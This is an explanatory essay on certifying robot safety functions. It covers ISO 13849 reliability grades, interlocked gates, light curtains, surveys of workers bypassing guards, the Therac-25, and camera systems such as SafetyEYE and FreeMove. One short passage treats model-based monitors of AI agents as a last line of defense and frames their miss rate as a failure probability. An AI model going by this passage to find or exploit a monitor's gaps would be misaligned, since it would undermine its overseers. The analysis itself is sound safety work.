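# Learned detectors in place of fences and interlocks: robot safety certification and the monitoring of AI agents

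## What a last line of defense is and how its reliability is measured

In safety engineering, a last line of defense is the final safeguard between a failure and the harm it could cause. For industrial robots, this was long a fence with an interlock on its gate. An interlock is a device that prevents a hazardous motion unless some condition holds, such as the gate being closed. Factories have since replaced many fences with sensors, and the newest candidate is a learned detector, a model trained on data to recognise something, in this case a person in a camera image. Anyone deciding whether such a model may serve as the last line of defense needs to know how often it will fail. Machine safety has an established way of measuring this, but engineers developed it for parts that wear out, and it fits trained models poorly.

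### One cell, two safeguards

A robot arm lifts castings off a conveyor, and a worker occasionally enters the cell to clear a jam. In one version of the cell, a fence surrounds the arm, and opening the gate cuts power to the motors. In the other, a camera over the floor replaces the fence. A trained model searches every image for people, and a controller cuts the power as soon as the model detects one.

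When a worker opens the gate of the fenced cell, the gate switch has to register the opening, the contactors (heavy relays that carry the motor current) have to open, and the arm has to be at rest before the worker reaches it. The cell also has to be empty before the arm restarts. *Robot safety*, a guide from the fence manufacturer Axelent, warns of people who remain inside, behind the detection devices. None of this depends on who the worker is or what they are wearing.

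The camera cell also needs working contactors and enough time to stop, but first the model has to recognise the worker as a person, whether standing or kneeling, in winter clothes or a welding mask, even in bad light or half hidden by a pallet. The rest of the safety chain acts only on the model's output.

Stopping the arm when someone comes near is a safety function in both cells, meaning a machine function whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury. It brings the machine to its safe state, which for a robot arm is usually standstill with the power off. Cutting the power does not make every robot safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. The gate is a hard limit, a restriction enforced by fixed rules or physical means, whose result does not depend on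 a trained model's judgment. The camera works through the same contactors but is not a hard limit, because it relies on a trained model.

If the model mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the robot stops unnecessarily. Engineers count this as a safe failure because it interrupts production but hurts nobody. A dangerous failure, as the British standards body BSI (2023) defines it, prevents the safety function from operating when needed or makes it less likely to operate. A contactor that has welded shut could cause a dangerous failure with either the gate or the camera. With the camera, the cause could also be that the model did not recognise a person.

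### Random and systematic failures

When a contactor welds, that is a random hardware failure. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the car industry's definition, under which such errors "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. Nobody can predict at which opening of the gate a particular contactor will weld, but manufacturers can count how many contactors of the same type fail. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the example of a type of which a tenth have failed dangerously after two million operations. The mean time to a dangerous failure is about 55,000 years if the gate opens once a day, but 57 years if it opens once a minute for 16 hours a day.

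A systematic failure comes from the design, the specification, the data or the way people use the machine. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, so it won't average out over time, and someone has to change the cause. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers, warns that even the best failure figures are of no benefit if, for example, a product runs in the wrong environment.

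Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. For that reason, according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), existing safety standards set no probability targets for software. Aviation also sets none and instead places requirements on the development process, which are stricter where a failure would do more damage.

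Where does a trained model belong? Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the clearest answer. Once training has ended and the model no longer changes, it is a fixed function: the same image always yields the same output, so an image that the model gets wrong once it gets wrong every time. A probability enters only through the world, which serves up some images more often than others. Pai defines the model's probability of failure as

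P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, 1(x) equals 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it does not, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs.

Suppose a model misses everyone who kneels in poor light and nobody else. In a plant where one entry in 10,000 involves someone kneeling in poor light, its probability of failure is 0.0001. In a plant where a night crew kneels to do repairs, and one entry in 50 is like that, the same model's probability of failure is 0.02, which is 200 times as high.

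Some of the camera system's failures are still random. Cables break, and sensor noise makes two pictures of the same scene differ slightly, so a borderline detection can succeed or fail by chance. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* goes further and treats all machine learning models as inherently stochastic. But missing the kneeling worker is the failure that matters for safety. It has a cause, probably too few such images in training, and it recurs whenever the scene does.

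Researchers disagree about whether to put numbers on failures of this kind. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls it "technically infeasible" to measure the safety of software through random failures, and objects that doing so does nothing to uncover the underlying design faults. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* defends the numbers for learned components, arguing that some faults will certainly remain and that techniques exist for estimating how likely they are to become active. Pai's formula suggests that both have a point. A number is possible, but it describes a model in a particular place, and it is only as good as the available knowledge of what happens there, including the rare scenes.

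### Performance Levels

ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), grades safety functions by Performance Level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The ranges below come from Hauke and colleagues' handbook and match those in Lundteigen's notes on the 2023 edition. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation, at 8,760 hours a year.

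| Performance Level | PFHD, per hour | Years of operation per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The performance level (PL) a safety function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Hauke and colleagues assign PL e for a paper-cutting guillotine, because the operator works at the blade all day and could hardly pull back in time. Lundteigen assigns PL d for a circular saw behind a door, and Axelent gives PL d as the minimum for software that limits a robot's range of motion.

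PL d covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to just under one in a million. For a cell that runs day and night, that is one failure in 1,140 years to one in 114 years. A company with 1,000 of these cells should expect between one and nine dangerous failures a year. Most will injure nobody, because someone also has to enter the cell while the safety function isn't working.

The grade covers the whole chain from the sensor to whatever cuts the power, and the hardware part of that chain can be extremely reliable. In the figures Ding and colleagues cite for an emergency stop from Siemens, the controller and its modules contribute 5 dangerous failures in a billion hours, and the pair of contactors about 1.5. Together they would use less than one per cent of what PL d allows. If the camera cell had the same controller and contactors, nearly all of its allowance would be left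 for failures of the camera and the computer behind it, and for the model's misses.

However, a good PFHD is not enough to earn the grade. The standard also requires measures against systematic failures and software faults, which it treats as qualitative and impossible to calculate. The PFHD in the table therefore leaves out the kind of failure to which a trained model is most prone.

### Categories, self-tests and shared causes

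ISO 13849-1 sorts control systems into five architectures, called Categories, by what happens when a part breaks. The gate can illustrate all five.

- **Category B** is a single chain of switch, logic and contactor. One weld in the contactor, and opening the gate no longer stops the arm.
- **Category 1** is the same chain made of parts that have proved themselves in similar safety uses, so the weld is less likely. Microprocessors and other complex electronics do not generally qualify, which would seem to rule out any computer that runs a neural network.
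- **Category 2** adds test equipment that checks the chain at intervals, for instance before each robot cycle. A weld that happens between two checks can still hurt someone.
- **Category 3** requires that no single fault disables the function. Usually this means redundancy, the doubling of parts: with two contactors in a row, one can weld and the other still cuts the power. Some faults may stay hidden until a second one joins them.
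- **Category 4** closes that gap. The system has to detect the first weld by the next opening of the gate at the latest, or, where it cannot, keep working as undetected faults add up.

The architecture caps the grade. By Hauke and colleagues' account a Category B system can reach at most PL b, Category 1 PL c, Category 2 PL d, and Categories 3 and 4 PL e. (Lundteigen's table is stricter and stops Category 3 at d.)

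Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a system's own tests detect. In Lundteigen's example of the busy door, the contactor fails dangerously at a rate of 2 per million hours. Tests catch 75 per cent of these failures, which leaves 0.5 per million hours undetected. Only the undetected failures enter the sum, provided that detecting the others brings the machine to its safe state in time. These tests detect broken parts, but a model can fail to detect a kneeling worker when no part is broken, and the computer it runs on would pass a memory test a second later.

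Redundancy does not protect against common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two programmable controllers that back each other up until an overvoltage in the power supply knocks out both. By Lundteigen's figures, if the two contactors on the busy door failed independently, the failure rate would drop from 5 in ten million per hour for one contactor to about 2 in a billion for the pair. Lundteigen instead assumes that 10 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, which gives a rate of about 5 in a hundred million for the pair, nearly all of it from shared causes. The second contactor then lowers the rate by a factor of ten instead of more than 200. Hauke and colleagues consider the benefit of redundancy almost gone at a 10 per cent share. The standard's checklist of countermeasures, such as separate cable routes and different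 technologies in the two channels, corresponds to a share of 2 per cent.

A trained model can itself be the shared cause of failure. A second computer running the same model on the same image protects against a broken computer but not against a missed detection. The remedy is diversity. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists the kinds recommended by a draft international report on AI in safety functions: models from different teams, different training data, different labelling rules, and different sensors. Only measurement can show how independent this makes two models' misses.

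### Failures per hour and failures on demand

PFHD suits a contactor, which can fail at any hour and then stays failed until someone replaces it. A detector's miss happens when a person walks in and may end when the person leaves, so the natural measure is the miss rate, the share of real cases that the detector fails to flag. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes both kinds of measure in safety engineering, failures per hour for parts in continuous operation and failures per use for parts that seldom have to act. ISO's standard uses an hourly figure because it covers only functions in continuous or frequent use.

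Multiplying the miss rate by the number of entries per hour gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes calculating the error rate allowed for a learned component from the hourly limit and the rate of demands. If a cell must stay under one dangerous failure in a million hours, the ceiling of PL d, and people enter it ten times an hour, the detector may miss no more than one entry in ten million. If someone enters once a day, it may miss about one in 42,000. The best image classifiers in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* erred on about one image in 100. A detector that missed entries at that rate would leave a worker unprotected about once every ten hours in a cell with ten entries an hour.

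A detector gets more than one image of each person, which can make it much more reliable. Pai gives the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety target is at most 2 missed signs in 10,000. The camera delivers 12 images on each approach, and the system confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least 6. Even if the model misses the sign in one image out of ten, the binomial formula gives only about one missed sign in 20,000.

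All of this assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. Pai defends this assumption for the aircraft. It looks doubtful for a worker who kneels behind a pallet, because successive images are nearly identical and a fixed model will tend to produce the same output for them. At the extreme, 12 images are no better than one, and the system misses one case in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

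The same question arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. A developer can restrain an agent with hard limits, such as withholding a permission, or with a model-based monitor, which is a trained model that judges the agent's actions and can block, pause or report them. If the monitor is the last line of defense, its miss rate is also a probability of failure on demand, and the harm it lets through per hour depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful.

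## Fences, interlocks and light curtains: how they work and how they fail

The gate of a robot cell has few parts that can fail, and engineers wire it so that most failures stop the arm. The fence is simpler still, but fingers fit through the mesh, and a fast arm would deform even a strong fence. Axelent therefore asks for at least 120 to 200 mm between the fence and the space where the arm may move, and for separate devices that limit the arm's motion.

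### Inside an interlocked gate

A common interlock design has a metal tongue on the gate and a switch with a matching slot on the frame. While the tongue is in the slot, two pairs of contacts inside the switch are closed and current flows through both. When a worker opens the gate, the tongue comes out and turns a cam, which pushes the contacts apart. The force comes from the worker's pull rather than a spring, so the contacts separate even if they have stuck together.

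Each pair of contacts has its own circuit, called a channel. Both channels lead to a safety relay, a device whose outputs are on only while current arrives through both. The outputs feed the coils of two contactors wired in series in the motors' power supply. A spring opens each contactor when its coil loses current. Opening the gate interrupts both channels, which switches off the relay's outputs, opens the contactors and cuts power to the motors. Engineers call this a Category 0 stop, a term unrelated to the Categories of ISO 13849-1.

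After the gate is shut, someone has to press a reset button before the arm can start again. The button should be outside the fence with a clear view of the cell, because a colleague could still be inside. The reset works only if both channels carry current and both contactors opened. The relay checks the contactors through an auxiliary contact on each one, which cannot close while the main contacts are stuck together. After the reset, the arm also needs a separate start command.

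If a forklift tears a wire in one channel, the current stops as it would if the gate opened, and the arm stops. Opening the gate would have interrupted both channels, so the relay detects the mismatch and stays off until someone repairs the wire. A welded contactor goes undetected until the gate next opens. The other contactor then cuts the power, but the reset fails, and the arm stays stopped until an electrician replaces the welded contactor.

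| Fault | When the gate next opens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A wire in one channel breaks | The arm has already stopped | No restart until repair |
| One contactor welds shut | The other contactor stops the arm | No restart until repair |
| A short circuit feeds current past the switch in one channel | The other channel stops the arm | The channels disagree, so no restart |
| The tongue breaks off and stays in the slot | Both channels stay on and the arm keeps running | The relay detects nothing |

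The broken tongue is dangerous because both channels depend on the same piece of metal. Designers guard against it with a sturdier mounting or a second switch.

In the other cases the gate is safe because the arm can run only while current flows. If the arm needed a signal to stop, a broken wire would block the signal and the arm would keep running. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, quote the European Machinery Directive's version of this rule, which requires the machine to stop or be unable to start if part of such a guard is missing or faulty.

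The same wiring can connect a safeguard that uses AI. In *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype in which an AI module supervises a lathe and a small robot. The module must maintain an "AI-Ready" signal over two channels, and production stops if the signal fails or the channels differ. This protects workers if the module crashes, but not if it runs normally and produces a wrong result.

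### Light curtains and laser scanners

A light curtain replaces the gate with a row of parallel light beams, usually infrared, that run from emitters in one post to receivers in another. Anything that blocks a beam switches off the curtain's outputs, which act on the contactors just as the gate switch does. A safety laser scanner needs only one housing. It sends out infrared light, measures the distance to objects that reflect it, and switches off its outputs if an object is inside a field the engineer has set around the machine. Neither device physically stops a person, so the arm must stop before a person can reach it.

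Neither device has to recognise a person. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for light curtains, IEC 61496-2 (2020), defines detection using a test piece, an opaque cylinder at least 150 mm long. The cylinder's diameter is the curtain's detection capability. If a manufacturer states 30 mm, the curtain must switch off its outputs when a 30 mm cylinder is anywhere in the field, whether the cylinder stands still at any angle or moves at up to 1.6 metres per second. The supplier must provide the test piece for curtains with a detection capability of 40 mm or finer.

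This solves the problem of the kneeling worker. A worker's body is opaque and thicker than the rod, whatever the clothing or light, so a curtain that detects the rod everywhere will also detect the worker. In one type of curtain that the standard describes, the beam spacing guarantees detection because the rod completely covers at least one beam in any position. The curtain also stops the arm for a cardboard box. Where a conveyor carries castings through the field, engineers have to add sensors, with fixed rules about their timing, to suspend the curtain while each casting passes.

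The remaining failures mostly happen when light reaches the receiver by another route. A shiny surface near the beams can reflect light around the rod. For Type 4 curtains, the strictest type, at distances of up to 3 metres, surfaces more than 131 mm from the beam must not be able to cause a dangerous failure this way. For Type 2, the least strict, the limit is 262 mm. Some curtains send their light to a reflector and back, and with these a high-visibility vest might return the light it should block. The standard therefore requires test pieces with retro-reflective, mirror-like and white surfaces. It also includes tests with incandescent lamps, fluorescent lamps and flashing beacons.

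The types also differ in how they cope with broken parts. Types 3 and 4 must have at least two outputs that switch off when something enters the field or the power fails. Type 2 needs only one such output and relies on periodic tests. Protection can be lost between tests, according to *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a guide by the sensor manufacturer Leuze.

Laser scanners come under IEC 61496-3, whose current edition dates from August 2025 and covers minimum object sizes from 30 to 200 mm. Scanners rely on reflected light, so very dark materials are hard to detect, and the standard addresses the minimum reflectivity of materials. Distance readings also scatter a little, so the standard uses a minimum probability of detection, and part of the safety margin around the field allows for this scatter. This probability is much easier to establish than a learned detector's miss rate, because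 the manufacturer can put a test piece in the field and take as many readings as necessary.

The scanner standard excludes "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected" from its scope. Passing it shows that a scanner detects objects of a certain size and reflectivity, so the result does not apply to a camera system that must first classify an object as a person or not.

### Bypassed safeguards

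Engineers calculate a gate's failure rate on the assumption that nobody tampers with it. Accident investigators for the German insurers suspected that people do, and Apfeld and colleagues used two questionnaires to find out how often people disable safeguards and why. The general one received 940 replies in 2004, about two thirds from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. Inspectors filled in the other during visits to metalworking plants, whenever they found a bypassed safeguard or staff pointed one out, and documented 202 cases.

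The 940 respondents estimated that almost 37 per cent of protective devices were bypassed, permanently or temporarily. Company safety specialists estimated just under a third. Both figures are informed opinions rather than counts. The 202 cases can't be used to calculate a rate either, because inspectors recorded only machines with a bypass and probably favoured bypasses that were easy to see. The cases are much better evidence of how people bypass protective devices.

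Bypassing a gate is easy. People often unscrewed the tongue from the gate and left it in the switch, bridged the contacts with a wire, or removed the switch. Leaving the tongue in the switch deliberately creates the one fault in the table above that the relay does not detect. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key. In ten cases the machine's manufacturer had supplied the means of bypassing the gate. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment does not explain the bypassing.

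About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made their work faster and more productive. Others wanted to watch the tool while it was cutting, or to clear jams and set up the machine more quickly. In about 9 per cent of cases, the work could not be done without the bypass. Where people had bypassed a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40 per cent of the machines had no safe way to do the task. In 69 per cent of cases, people left the bypass in place for automatic operation after the task.

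Operators also rated the danger lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the operators' low rating to experience, because someone who has worked at a bypassed machine for months without an accident comes to regard it as safe. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had happened on the 202 machines, though the bypass did not necessarily cause each one.

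*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2 per cent of machines, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 37 per cent in the earlier study. DGUV's press statement on that study speaks of 37 per cent of machines, but the study asked about protective devices, and a machine can have several. The later survey also covered more industries. In wood and metalworking alone, the estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. More than half of the respondents nevertheless believed that bypassing had become rarer over the previous ten years.

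Management seems to matter a great deal. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, and 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by bypassing. Elsewhere, the figures were 22.9 per cent and 17.9 per cent.

If a tenth of gates are permanently out of action and people enter all cells equally often, the safeguard does not work for one entry in ten. The previous section's example for PL d, with ten entries an hour, allowed one miss in ten million entries. The estimate of a tenth is rough and covers machines of every kind, not only robot cells. It would still have to be too high by several orders of magnitude before welded contactors became the main reason gates fail to protect people.

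This favours sensors to some extent. In DGUV's survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that people bypassed movable guards frequently or permanently. Only 14.9 per cent said so of protective devices, a group that includes light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls. DGUV's explanation is that these get in the way less. Asked what would help most, 72.4 per cent chose "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery or controls that detect a bypass. Di Paco and colleagues' prototype detects a bypass by reporting tampering if the lathe runs in automatic mode with its door open. A learned detector that caused fewer unnecessary stops would give workers less reason to disable it. That is an argument for treating convenience as a safety property, but it does not resolve the question of the detector's miss rate.

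### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The machine treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a powerful beam could give the patient a massive overdose.

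The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 had a computer only to make an existing machine more convenient to use. They could work without it and kept their own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware. One programmer had written the software, reusing parts of the Therac-6 program. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

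Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went into service, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses from them. Some of the patients died. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. Four more overdoses followed. Two were in Tyler, Texas, where an operator edited the treatment data so quickly that parts of the program running at the same time lost synchronization. The intense beam overwhelmed the machine's radiation monitors, which indicated a low dose.

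The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner describe in the Tyler deaths, but it had kept its hardware interlocks, and nobody was injured. The error went unrecognised there until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's good safety record therefore gave AECL little evidence about the software, because the interlocks had prevented the error from causing injuries.

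The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be sure it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Leveson and Turner advise against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and against making software solely responsible for safety.

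The Therac-25 case shows the danger of judging a replacement by the record of a system that still had its interlocks, but it does not settle whether a learned detector may replace a gate. The Therac-25 ran on ordinary, poorly documented code. AECL had one program set up the beam and do much of the checking, so a single error could defeat both. A person detector in a robot cell can be separate from the program that moves the arm, which removes that weakness. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on a software error alone, since AECL's slow response to reports of injuries contributed. Unlike the Therac-25's software, a learned detector has no faulty line of code to correct when investigators find a mistake.

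### What a certifier can check

Two channels and two contactors, each on or off, give 16 combinations, and the arm should have power in only one of them. The possible faults are also limited. An annex to the scanner standard lists single faults, and a tester can produce such faults one at a time and check whether the outputs switch off. Leveson and Turner say that hardware in general fails in fewer ways than software, so its failures are easier to protect against. For light curtains and scanners, *EN/IEC 61496*, by the safety-equipment manufacturer Pilz, lists further tests for temperature, humidity, electrical interference, mechanical stress and outside light, and says that an independent body must examine the type of device.

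A certifier has to check that an interlock is what it appears to be, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years. Lists of electrical faults also don't cover a worker who bypasses a guard switch with a spare tongue, the key that normally operates the switch when the guard closes, so designers have to make bypassing difficult and, preferably, unnecessary.

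In the camera cell, a tester could produce the same electrical faults, but not the missed kneeling worker.

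## Cameras and measured distance replace the fence, 2006 to 2021

A light curtain stops the robot whenever something crosses a fixed line, even if the arm is at the far end of the cell. That wastes production time and rules out jobs in which a person and a robot work on the same part. Intel, which supplied chips for one of the camera systems described below, describes a car suspension assembly with two 10 kg components. The robot lifts and moves the heavy part while a worker drives bolts into hard-to-align holes. Intel says this saves 19 seconds per piece, but it only works if the robot can keep moving with someone nearby.

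### Limiting force or keeping a distance

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allowed people and robots to share a space in its 2011 edition, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added detail in 2016. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, list the four permitted methods:

- **Safety-rated monitored stop:** the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
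- **Hand guiding:** the person leads the arm by hand.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people while it moves, but too gently to injure them.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it.

A force-limited robot has to register contact and stop, keeping the force and pressure of the contact within limits. It doesn't need to detect anyone at a distance. Denenberg (2019), in *3D sensors*, compares this to parking by touch, where the driver stops on bumping the car behind. The limits depend on the kind of contact. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the current standard distinguishes trapping a hand from pushing an arm aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for large surfaces.

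Force-limited robots have to be weak. Modern Machine Shop's *Can Vision and Artificial Intelligence Make Every Robot Collaborative?* puts their typical payload at no more than about 10 kg, including the gripper. Force limiting also doesn't help if the tool itself is dangerous, as Veo Robotics' *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) points out, though Veo was selling the alternative. Even so, IBF Solutions reports that force limiting has become much more important in practice in recent years, usually without a fence. In those cells a weaker robot replaced the fence, so nobody had to solve the problem of detecting people.

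Speed and separation monitoring works with strong, fast robots because it forbids contact while the robot is moving. It therefore depends on measuring where people are. Clara Vu, a co-founder of Veo, calls it "fundamentally a perception problem" in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, the standard's types of collaboration are now hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and force limiting, and no longer include the monitored stop.

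The new edition also changed the reliability robot makers have to show. The 2011 edition required PL d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions generally. The 2025 edition gives each safety function its own default level, such as PL d for a stop triggered by a protective device and PL c for an emergency stop. Designers can depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment, and very weak robots usually need only PL b. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of the standard under its Machinery Directive, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

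### The protective separation distance

Suppose a worker walks straight towards an arm that is swinging straight towards the worker. At some moment the system has to order a stop. The arm does not react at once, and then it needs time to brake, while the worker keeps walking. The protective separation distance is the gap at which the order has to come if the arm is to be at rest before the two meet. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

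Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person travels during the reaction time Tr and the stopping time Ts, which is the integral of the person's speed over that period. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer uses a constant 1.6 metres per second, and the integral becomes 1.6 × (Tr + Ts). Sr is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, which is its speed multiplied by Tr. Ss is how far the robot travels while braking.

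The other three terms allow for imperfect measurement. C is how far part of a body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Zd is the uncertainty about the person's position, and Zr is the uncertainty about the robot's.

A robot arm might, for example, move at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.3 metres.

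| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, Sh | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, Sr | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| Robot's stopping distance, Ss | given | 0.30 m |
| Allowances, C + Zd + Zr | given | 0.32 m |
| Protective separation distance, Sp | sum | 1.57 m |

About half of the distance comes from the worker's walking. If the worker runs at 3 metres per second, that part, Sh, grows to 1.5 metres, and a distance of 1.57 metres is no longer enough.

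A slower robot can come much closer to a person. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, it stops in less than a tenth of a second, and the required distance shrinks to about 0.62 metres. These systems therefore slow the robot first and stop it only if the person keeps approaching.

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.16 metres to the required separation for the person's movement and, at full speed, 0.15 metres for the robot's. Moel (2020) notes in *How Snappy Is Your Robot?* that delay in the robot controller also adds distance, and adds more the faster the robot moves.

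The formula has no term for a person the sensor fails to detect. It covers late detection and small position errors, but only if the person is eventually detected. A brief miss acts like extra reaction time, and a designer could allow for it with extra distance. In this example, a one-second miss adds 3.1 metres, about twice the separation distance itself. If a learned detector misses a kneeling worker in every image, no distance is large enough.

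### SafetyEYE

Pilz addressed the perception problem with SafetyEYE, a stereo camera system. It won an award at a German automation trade fair in 2006, according to *Pilz SafetyEYE is Automation Product of the Year 2007*. *3D Monitoring Assures Safe Operation for Automated Foundry Equipment*, in Foundry Management & Technology, reported that early users included four Daimler plants in Europe. The best technical description is in *High dynamic range CMOS (HDRC) imagers for safety systems* (Strobel and Döttling, 2013). Döttling had managed SafetyEYE's development at Pilz.

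Three cameras point down at the cell from a metal plate several metres above it. A computer compares the three images and uses the shifts between them to calculate where every visible surface is. An engineer has already drawn virtual zones around the robot on a PC. The computer checks at least every 50 milliseconds whether anything has entered a zone. An object in a warning zone triggers a light or a sound, or slows the robot, while an object in a detection zone stops it.

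SafetyEYE therefore detected objects without needing to recognise people. Pilz designed it to detect human bodies at up to 7.5 metres, but a vehicle or a crate in the same place would also have stopped the robot. Himmelsbach and colleagues list it among the systems for which it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell people from other things, and which therefore treat a driverless vehicle like a worker. Engineers could work around this in a particular cell by setting up several zones and using fixed rules to distinguish vehicles from people by the order in which they entered the zones.

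Most of the safety engineering went into making sure the distance measurement was valid. Two different algorithms calculated the 3D data, and the computer had two channels. Reference markers in the cell showed whether the cameras had moved or something was interfering with the view. Other tests checked for cables or similar objects hanging close to the lens and hiding part of the scene. The system had to stay safe in glare, darkness, steam and smoke. The fastest total reaction time was 165 milliseconds, which would lengthen the separation distance in the worked example from 1.57 to 1.77 metres.

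Strobel and Döttling call SafetyEYE the first certified stereoscopic camera system for series use, and cite a certificate from the German accident insurers' test body for the wood and metal trades. The word "stereoscopic" matters because DGUV's *Vision-based protective devices* mentions another certified camera system, which detected a test pattern. Strobel and Döttling also thought safe camera technology was still at an early stage in 2013, because a more complex sensor makes the safety requirements harder and more costly to meet.

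SafetyEYE's zones stayed where the engineer had drawn them. To use the separation formula fully, a system has to track the arm and the people as both move. It also has to account for places the cameras can't see, since a worker can be hidden behind a pallet or the robot itself. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, identified these hidden areas as a potential safety risk of this approach.

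### FreeMove and its certificate

Veo Robotics, founded in 2016 near Boston, set out to solve both problems with a product called FreeMove. The system had up to eight time-of-flight sensors around the edge of the cell. Each sent out infrared light and measured how long the light took to return, which gave a distance for every pixel. According to Denenberg, another Veo co-founder, the system updated its 3D map of the cell 30 times a second.

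Denenberg explains that when a flat laser scanner detects legs a few metres away, it has to stop the robot because the person's arms could be much closer. A 3D system can let the robot continue until the person reaches out.

Veo built nearly every part of its system in duplicate. Each sensor had two imagers viewing the same scene, so the electronics could compare their images pixel by pixel. Two motherboards in an industrial computer processed the data separately, and a safety processor compared the results. Before the system was certified, The Robot Report wrote that it could override the robot's program and stop the robot if there was any fault. According to Veo, the computer weighed 128 kg and a full system used about 1,600 watts.

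As with any duplicated computer, using two motherboards catches broken parts but not an error in a program they share. SafetyEYE's two different stereo algorithms offered some protection against such errors.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, certified FreeMove in April 2021 to PL d, Category 3, the levels that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required. Veo had planned certification for the end of 2020. Patrick Sobalvarro, Veo's chief executive, said it had taken four years to get the vision algorithms, redundancy, health monitoring and "provability" right (Demaitre, 2021, *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove*).

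Testing every possible failure would have taken thousands of tries, Sobalvarro said, so Veo relied on a failure modes, effects and diagnostics analysis, an established way to obtain failure rates for hardware. Engineers using this method work out how each component could fail and what would follow, and estimate how many of the failures the system's own tests would detect. After certification, Veo released new software every few months, and TÜV Rheinland reviewed each release, according to *Veo Robotics Unveils System That Furthers Human-Robot Cooperation*.

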